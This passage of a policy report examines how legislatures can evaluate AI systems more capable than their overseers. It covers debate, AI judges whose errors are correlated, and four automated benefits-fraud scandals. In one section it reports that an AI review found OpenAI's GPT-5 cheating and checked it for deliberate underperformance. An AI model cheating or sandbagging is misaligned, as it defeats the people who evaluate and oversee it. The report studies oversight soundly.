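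AI may make such proofs much easier to get. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress has sped up on three measures, which are concentrated in mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers automatically in these fields, so developers can train models on the results. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

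Proofs work well for software that calculates taxes, counts votes or protects records, because a legislature can state exactly what the software should do. A requirement like "pay at least the legal minimum" is easy to write formally, but "refuse only people who are fit to work" is hard. A correct proof of the wrong statement would still pass the check, so people who know the law have to read the statement.

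### Letting rival systems argue

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. Proponents hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending one. A committee that could not assess a flood model for itself might still follow an argument about whether the model had left out a river.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, though they still made many mistakes. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance.

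*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared AI debate with advice from a single AI system, using disputed factual claims about COVID-19. Debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9 per cent overall, while the single adviser lowered it by 1.3 per cent. A committee that hears only from the provider is in much the same position as the people with one adviser.

Debate suits factual disputes in which both sides can see the evidence and a judge can recognise a mistake once someone points it out. It fails if the debaters share a mistake, since neither will raise it. It also gets weaker as the gap in ability widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research that tested oversight in four games. For a given gap between overseer and system, debate succeeded more often than the other methods, but every method succeeded less often as the system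 grew stronger.

### Disputed values and slow effects

Suppose the AI system correctly predicts that a stricter test for back pain would save $200 million and leave 3,000 more people in poverty. A trial could confirm both figures, but neither a trial nor a proof could show whether the saving was worth the added poverty. Unless members also accept the system's values, calling it a better judge of policy than officials can only mean that it predicts consequences better.

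A model has something like values, because its training leads it to favour some outcomes. In Park's experiments, models ranked the groups that a business decision would affect. Training a model towards its developer's chosen values changed which groups it ranked first but did not make it neutral. A legislature that adopted such a model's recommendations would partly adopt its developer's priorities. Debate can expose these priorities, but a judge's preference for one side's values does not show that the other side made an error.

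Systems are also hard to evaluate when their effects take years to appear. If the system redesigns nursery education to raise people's earnings at 30, members will wait about 26 years for the result. By then the provider will have replaced the model many times, so the result will be weak evidence about the version in use. Members could look at reading scores at age seven instead, but only if someone knows how well those scores predict earnings. If only the AI system knows, members are relying on it to evaluate itself.

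Legislatures can partly avoid the problem of evaluating a system more capable than their evaluators by deciding in advance what would count as failure. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI agents that take too many small actions for anyone to review, such as an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. Approving each message would defeat the purpose of having the secretary, while reviewing its overall pattern of behaviour might come too late to prevent harm. The paper proposes that the person in charge set rules and limits before the agent starts, along with conditions for calling in a human, then inspect the agent's work and revise the rules.

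For the benefits system, the law could forbid cutting any group's payments by more than 5 per cent in a year, and suspend the system if poverty among disabled people rose two percentage points above the system's own forecast. These crude limits would sometimes stop a good policy and would miss any harm nobody had thought of, but members could enforce them without understanding the policy or waiting 26 years.

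### AI models as evaluators

If an AI system is too capable for people to evaluate, another AI model might evaluate it. Researchers and companies already use models to judge other models' answers because they are fast and cheap. But the judge may make the same mistakes as the system it evaluates.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared the marks nine AI judges gave to 39 models. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model correct 71 per cent of the time and a larger Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice questions with known answers, by 51 per cent to 41. The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became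 more capable.

Evidence that models favour their own answers is less consistent. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. But *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own answers, nine were biased against them and three showed no clear bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that early studies often confused bias with quality, since a good model may prefer its own answer because it is better. A legislature should therefore test the judge it plans to use.

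Shared errors are the more serious worry, because choosing a judge from another company may not remove them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases where the researchers had a trusted label. They then calculated how many fully independent judges would supply as much information as each group:

| Group of AI judges | Average accuracy | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
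|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each used in two ways | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88% |
| One GPT, one Claude and one Grok model | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 92% |

The GPT, Claude and Grok models come from competing companies, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, so using models from several developers may still help a little. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that both made errors in the same places.

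### Why two evaluators can count for less than two

The table's fourth column equals n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For two judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.56, this gives 2/1.56, or about 1.3 judges.

The earlier audit example shows how this affects a vote. One evaluator catches 80 per cent of failing systems and wrongly flags 10 per cent of sound ones. When that evaluator flagged the system, members' estimate of the chance of failure rose from 10 to 47 per cent. A second, equally accurate evaluator then flags the system too.

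If the two evaluators' errors are independent, both will flag a failing system with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, and a sound one with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. The chance of failure rises to 88 per cent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, these probabilities become:

Failing system: 0.64 + 0.56 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 73 per cent

Sound system: 0.01 + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 6 per cent

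The chance of failure now rises only to 57 per cent. In Goldman's terms, the second evaluator is now much like one of the guru's followers. With complete correlation, the chance would stay at 47 per cent.

Shared errors also cause more failing systems to pass. Out of 100 failing systems, two independent evaluators would both miss about four, while the correlated pair would both miss about 13. Members who saw clean reports from two different companies' models would probably not suspect this.

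### When the legislature uses the provider's model

Legislatures are beginning to use AI for their own work, as the British and German science offices already do. Commercial models are the easiest to adopt, but some come from companies that legislators are trying to oversee.

Suppose an aide asks a commercial assistant to summarise the audit of the claims system, and the assistant and the claims system use the same underlying model. If that model misreads a certain kind of medical record, the claims system may have wrongly refused claims, and the assistant may describe the auditors' objections as unconvincing. The assistant therefore doesn't give the aide an independent second opinion. New instructions may not help much if the problem lies in the model's training. Park calculates that a model must depart about three times as far from its normal behaviour to reverse a recommendation it makes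 99 per cent of the time as to reverse one it makes 90 per cent of the time.

An office can reduce the risk by recording which model it used, using another provider's model when assessing a company's product, and having a person read the main documents. The research on shared errors suggests that having a person read the documents matters more than switching providers.

### Whether evaluation can keep pace

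Optimists expect AI to strengthen evaluators as well as the systems they evaluate. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review caught many cases of the model cheating and helped METR judge that it was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. In the COVID-19 experiment, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 per cent accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for human judges. Hossain and colleagues also suggest managing shared errors by measuring them on a small set of cases with trusted answers before relying on a group of judges. For disability claims, a panel of doctors could prepare such a set.

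The other position is that legislatures should not delegate what they cannot check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives this view some support. It reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Within a year, models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, so this weakness may not last. But an AI that designs good tests could still share blind spots with the AI that takes them, and trusted answers are hardest to get where the system most exceeds human experts.

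A strict ban on delegating judgements that legislatures cannot check would be too broad, since they also rely on generals and diplomats whose judgement they cannot fully test. But generals and diplomats have rivals who trained differently and will say when they disagree. If leading AI models increasingly make the same mistakes, a second model's opinion offers less protection, and a legislature has more reason to insist on a check that does not depend on one.

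The benefits system could still choose retraining courses, because members can compare outcomes, and forecast the number of claims, because they can check the forecasts against actual claims. Members should decide for themselves how many people to leave in poverty to save $200 million. They should also hesitate to let the system redesign nursery education for the whole country when they could try its plan in some districts first and keep the old schools open in the rest.

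## Cases in which scrutiny did or did not end an automated system

Evidence of failure ends an AI system only if someone who can stop the system sees it and acts on it. Australia, the US state of Michigan, the Netherlands and the city of Rotterdam have each used an automated system to look for fraud or overpayment among people on benefits, and each eventually stopped its system or changed how it worked. The systems were simpler than today's AI models, but they judged the same kind of people as the hypothetical disability claims system, and official investigations have since established much of what each government knew.

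### What the four governments automated

Australia's scheme, which became known as Robodebt, relied on averaging people's income. People on benefits had to report what they earned each fortnight. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other half. The scheme would assume they had earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 on benefits. The government would demand money back unless they could show what they had actually earned, sometimes several years earlier. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the plan was to make 866,857 checks and save about a billion dollars.

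Michigan's MiDAS system decided whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a federal appeals court case, describes software that followed logic trees and recorded fraud if a claimant failed to return a questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, so someone overpaid by $1,000 might owe $5,000, including repayment.

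The Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past childcare benefit applications to pick out new ones that looked wrong, for officials to check by hand. The model used nationality as an indicator, which the Dutch data protection authority later ruled discriminatory. But the Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, attributes much of the harm to the rules and officials around the model. Officials stopped payments to whole groups of parents at once. They could also reclaim a whole year's benefit if a parent had missed a signature or not paid all of their own share of the fees.

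Rotterdam delegated the least to its algorithm, which identified welfare recipients who might be receiving money unlawfully so that the city could call them in for another check.

| System | First known warning | Official evaluator | What the evaluator examined | Period | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Government legal advice, 2014 | Ombudsman, 2017 | Documents that departments supplied and explained | July 2015 to November 2019 | The government, while fighting court cases |
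| MiDAS | Judges hearing appeals, April 2014 | State auditor, 2016 | The system's controls and the results of appeals | October 2013 to August 2015 without staff review | The agency |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Officials, late 2012 | National ombudsman, 2017 | The treatment of 232 families | All-or-nothing repayment until December 2019 | The cabinet, under pressure from parliament |
| Rotterdam | City audit office, 2021 | City audit office, 2021 | The algorithm's variables and the city's controls | 2017 to 2021 | The city |

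All four official evaluators were independent of the people who built the systems. Independence was not enough to make them effective, because two arrived after the main decision or looked at only part of the problem, and one received a false account of the evidence.

### Judges who could correct only one case

In Michigan, the judges who heard appeals against the unemployment agency noticed the fault first. In April 2014, almost seven months after the agency's automated system, MiDAS, began operating, one of them threw out a fraud finding against a landscaping worker who had accurately reported quitting a job. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprinted Detroit Free Press investigation, describes several such rulings. One claimant had faxed the agency a form, but the agency stored faxes in a separate system that MiDAS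 could not read.

The agency was also paying a contractor, CSG Government Solutions, to report on MiDAS. In two reports from 2014, CSG mostly praised the system's efficiency but mentioned that the original documents for older cases were often missing. Journalists found the reports and the judges' rulings through a freedom of information request.

The Michigan Auditor General's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016) came out six months after the state's unemployment agency had stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), judges had upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that people appealed, and had reversed, dismissed, changed or sent back the rest.

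Even so, appeals could not show how often MiDAS was wrong. People with a strong case are more likely to appeal, and only about 7 per cent of the fraud findings from that period ended in an appeal decision. If all the other findings had been correct, the overall error rate would have been only about 7 per cent. To measure that rate, someone had to re-examine the cases that nobody had appealed.

The agency eventually did, and early results made public in December 2016 showed that 93 per cent of the findings the computer had made alone were wrong. Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) attributes this figure to the state auditor, but WCMU's *State Supreme Court to hear case involving thousands of Michigan residents* (2018) describes an internal review, which fits the agency's own account better.

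*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) reports that the agency re-examined 62,784 fraud findings. It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator. The two groups may have contained different kinds of case, but an error rate of 44 per cent is weak support for adding a human to the process. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat, so they owed the overpayment but should not have faced the penalty.

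MiDAS kept deciding fraud cases without human review for 15 months after the April 2014 ruling. If it made findings at a steady rate, about 23,500 of the wrong ones came after that ruling. A blind re-check of a few hundred files that spring could have revealed the problem, but the judges' job was to decide individual appeals.

The agency had a strong reason to hide its mistakes, so its admission is more believable than a report of no mistakes would have been. But it admitted them under new leadership, with lawsuits under way, more than a year after it had changed the system.

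### Evaluators who relied on the department

Robodebt is the clearest example of a government keeping a system after an evaluation cleared it. In January 2017, after public criticism, the department running the scheme paused it to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation. The Ombudsman asked the social services department for any legal advice it had on averaging people's income. That department sent two pieces of advice combined in one document. The earlier, from 2014, warned that averaging might not be consistent with social security law.

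A Royal Commission later found that officials had falsely told the Ombudsman that the 2014 legal advice concerned a different proposal and that the government had since revised it. They also withheld the instructions given to the lawyers in 2014, which would have shown that the proposal was essentially the same. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law and government policy, and the scheme resumed.

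The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, but did not have enough admissible evidence to refer the official for prosecution. It found that a second official involved in the response had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

The Ombudsman controlled the investigation's staff and what it published, but depended on the departments for evidence. It obtained the crucial advice but could not understand that advice without the instructions. Robodebt ran for another 31 months after the April 2017 report, well over half its total duration. Ministers had previously had to defend the scheme themselves, but after the report they could cite an independent investigation that supported them. A mistaken clearance can therefore leave a legislature worse off than no evaluation.

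The department running Robodebt had also hired the consulting firm PwC to help fix the scheme's problems. The Royal Commission found that the department paid the full contract price without receiving the final report, which was substantially finished. It held the department's head responsible and thought the purpose was to keep the Ombudsman from learning that the scheme was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission disagreed that the head's conduct had been corrupt. The report never became evidence that parliament could use.

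Members of the Dutch parliament had even more trouble getting information about childcare benefit. In August 2017 the national ombudsman reported that the tax authority had treated 232 families unfairly. The following month, members asked whether the parents had suffered unnecessary harm. The junior finance minister, Eric Wiebes, replied that there was no sign of it, an answer he later called "idiotic" under oath. Nobody had told him that a specialist in the benefits department had written a memo that March describing the department's mistakes and recommending compensation.

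The inquiry found that officials had repeatedly given parliament late, incomplete and incorrect information. Dutch law lets the government withhold officials' "personal policy views", and departments often applied this exception too broadly. The inquiry's chair said that the outcomes officials wanted had influenced what they gave parliament and even what they put in court files (Van Dam, 2020, *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*).

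The day after the inquiry's last public hearing, the Dutch government sent parliament a 2016 memo that proposed labelling every parent who owed more than €3,000 as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence. The aim was to process 7,000 requests for easier repayment terms quickly. The cabinet later expressed regret that other correspondence had not surfaced during the inquiry.

Ministers were often badly informed too. In 2015 senior tax officials noted that they should tell politicians about a "dilemma" in targeting parents as a group. They assumed, without figures to support it, that about 80 per cent of these parents had done something wrong and 20 per cent had not. The item stayed on their to-do list for a long time, then disappeared. Members who questioned a minister could learn only what officials had chosen to pass on, so better questions would not always have helped.

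### Who stopped each system

The Australian government stopped Robodebt after its chief legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. By then, people with debts had taken the government to court. One of them, Deanna Amato, won an order that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government consented to the order, according to the Senate committee report quoted by barnoldlaw (2022), and a successful class action followed.

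A court could succeed where the Ombudsman and parliament had not, because it could give a binding answer to a legal question. The case did not require anyone to measure how often the scheme was wrong, since the lawfulness of its method did not depend on how many of the debts were real.

A Senate committee had come close in June 2017, when it recommended suspending the scheme until the government fixed its unfair procedures. The government could ignore the recommendation because the scheme had no expiry date and needed no new vote. Officials had warned in 2015 that averaging would require a change in the law, but the government never asked parliament for one, so members never voted on the feature that made the scheme unlawful. In the benefits example, by contrast, the law lapses in December unless members renew it, so the company and the agency have to win a vote to keep the system.

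In August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency itself stopped using MiDAS to make fully automated fraud decisions. It has not fully explained why. The appeals backlog had peaked at more than 26,000 cases that April, and local journalists were reporting on people wrongly accused. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, credits years of public criticism for the change. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a federal lawsuit settlement that made the change binding. When the state auditor reported in February 2016, a bill to regulate MiDAS was still waiting for a committee hearing.

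The auditor had also helped create the problem. Carr writes that, before MiDAS, the auditor found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. Michigan's unemployment fund was deep in debt to the federal government, and the agency turned to automation to find the money. An audit that counts overpayments but not false accusations can push an agency towards a system that falsely accuses more people.

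Dutch courts prolonged the harsh treatment of parents for years. In December 2012, the highest administrative court upheld the tax authority's decision to reclaim a whole year's benefit, although the law did not explicitly require it. Officials then told ministers that there was no choice. The court did not change its position until October 23, 2019, two weeks after two junior ministers agreed to work on a fairer method. The new method took effect that December.

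Parliament did make a difference once members knew more. In early November 2019, they pressed the government to suspend forced debt collection in related cases, which the minister had decided to continue. The full inquiry came a year later, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The inquiry's report also blamed parliament for passing an extremely strict law. In 2004 the government's legal advisers had recommended a clause letting officials make exceptions for hardship, but members approved the law without one.

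Rotterdam is the best example of an official evaluation that may have been enough to end an automated system. *Gekleurde technologie*, a 2021 report by the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, found that the algorithm might produce biased results, partly because it used a variable that was a proxy for poor literacy. Nobody could trace how the city had made its ethical choices, and people called in for a check could not properly see the algorithm's role. The audit office also found that the city did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods.

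Four days after the audit office published its report, FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union and a civil rights group, asked the city council to stop profiling people until it knew whether this could be done lawfully. The city executive accepted all six of the audit office's recommendations, but these were about managing algorithms better. In July, the executive's plan, Gemeente Rotterdam (2021), proposed an algorithm expert and an advisory board.

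Rotterdam stopped using the algorithm the same year. The audit probably contributed, though the timing alone does not prove it. In 2023, journalists at Lighthouse Reports and Wired who had obtained the model reported that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. The audit office had identified a risk of bias, and the journalists could measure the bias because they could run the model.

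### Why Rotterdam found it easier to stop

Weaker evidence is enough to justify withdrawing an automated system when doing so would cause little disruption. Rotterdam's algorithm only suggested which benefit recipients to check, so the city could choose them in other ways and keep paying benefits as usual. The city did not need to know exactly how biased the algorithm was before giving it up.

The other governments had come to depend on the money, so losing it looked like a cost of stopping to the people responsible for their budgets. Robodebt was supposed to save about a billion dollars. The Dutch benefits department received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover at least that much every year by paying out less. Its managers worked towards this target until 2019.

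Part of that cost was imaginary, because a government has to return money it collects wrongly. Michigan's agency was refunding more than $20.8 million in 2017. A court approved another $20 million for about 3,000 people in 2024, more than eight years after the computer stopped deciding cases alone. A legislature should therefore ask an audit office to check the savings claimed for a system as well as its error rate. For example, if a third of the savings came from people who owed nothing, members should exclude that third from the cost of withdrawal.

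In some cases, stronger evidence would not have been enough to end a system. The Senate committee had identified serious problems with Robodebt but could only recommend a pause. Congress let federal agencies keep screening staff with polygraphs after the Office of Technology Assessment found no good evidence that this worked. In both cases, the officials using the system could continue without legislators' approval.

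Australia has tried to make future evaluators harder to mislead. The Australian Senate's *Chapter 1* describes a bill to strengthen the Ombudsman's powers, as the Royal Commission recommended, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission says the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman are now in force. Stronger powers will help more when an agency refuses to hand over a document than when an official provides it with a false explanation, unless investigators can also question the people who wrote it.

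### Systems that passed, and newer AI

Robodebt is one bad clearance, which is not enough to show that evaluators are usually wrong when they clear a system. Three of the nine algorithms in the Dutch national audit also passed and stayed in use. None has become known as a scandal on the scale of Robodebt, although the auditors did not measure their own error rate. To learn how far members can trust a clean report, someone would have to retest a random sample of systems that had passed.

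Route Fifty reported in March 2026 that Michigan was using AI to help process food aid applications, partly to reduce errors, and that this had revived worries about MiDAS. It is too early to say whether an evaluation will affect the new system's future. The state could start with the blind re-check it lacked in 2014. The sample should include refusals as well as approvals, because a tool meant to reduce payment errors could do so by turning away people who qualify.

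### How much four scandals can show

These cases are well documented because something went badly wrong. If an audit office finds a fault during a pilot and the agency fixes it, there may be no lawsuit, inquiry or newspaper investigation. Suppose official evaluations catch the faults in 40 of 50 bad systems early, and the other ten become scandals. A study of only those ten would find that evaluation had failed every time, even though it had worked for 80 per cent of the bad systems. The four cases therefore show ways that scrutiny can fail, but not how often it does.

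They also do not reliably show what ended each system. Michigan faced appeals, press reports and political pressure at about the same time, and Dutch ministers, judges and members of parliament all changed course within a few weeks. Removing any one of these influences might have delayed the outcome by a month or years. The official reports have gaps too. The Dutch inquiry's task, for example, did not include the tax authority's risk profiles or parliament's own role.

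Robodebt relied on a simple division by 26, yet governments took four years to stop it. Government lawyers had questioned its legality before it began, and officials kept that from people who could have acted. Michigan's rules were also simple, and the agency still had to re-examine tens of thousands of files to learn how often they had led to a wrong finding. Complicated technology did not cause the difficulty in either case, so these cases don't show that an advanced AI model would take much longer to stop. A legislature with a right to see internal documents could remove some of the same obstacles with an advanced system, however complicated the model was.

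The technical difficulty will matter more for people whose claims an AI model refuses. Someone with a Robodebt notice could use the right payslips to prove that they had earned nothing in a particular fortnight. The landscaping worker in Michigan could point to the report the agency had received. If an AI model refuses someone disability benefit after weighing hundreds of details in their medical records, they may have no single document that proves it wrong, so judges hearing appeals would see fewer obvious mistakes.
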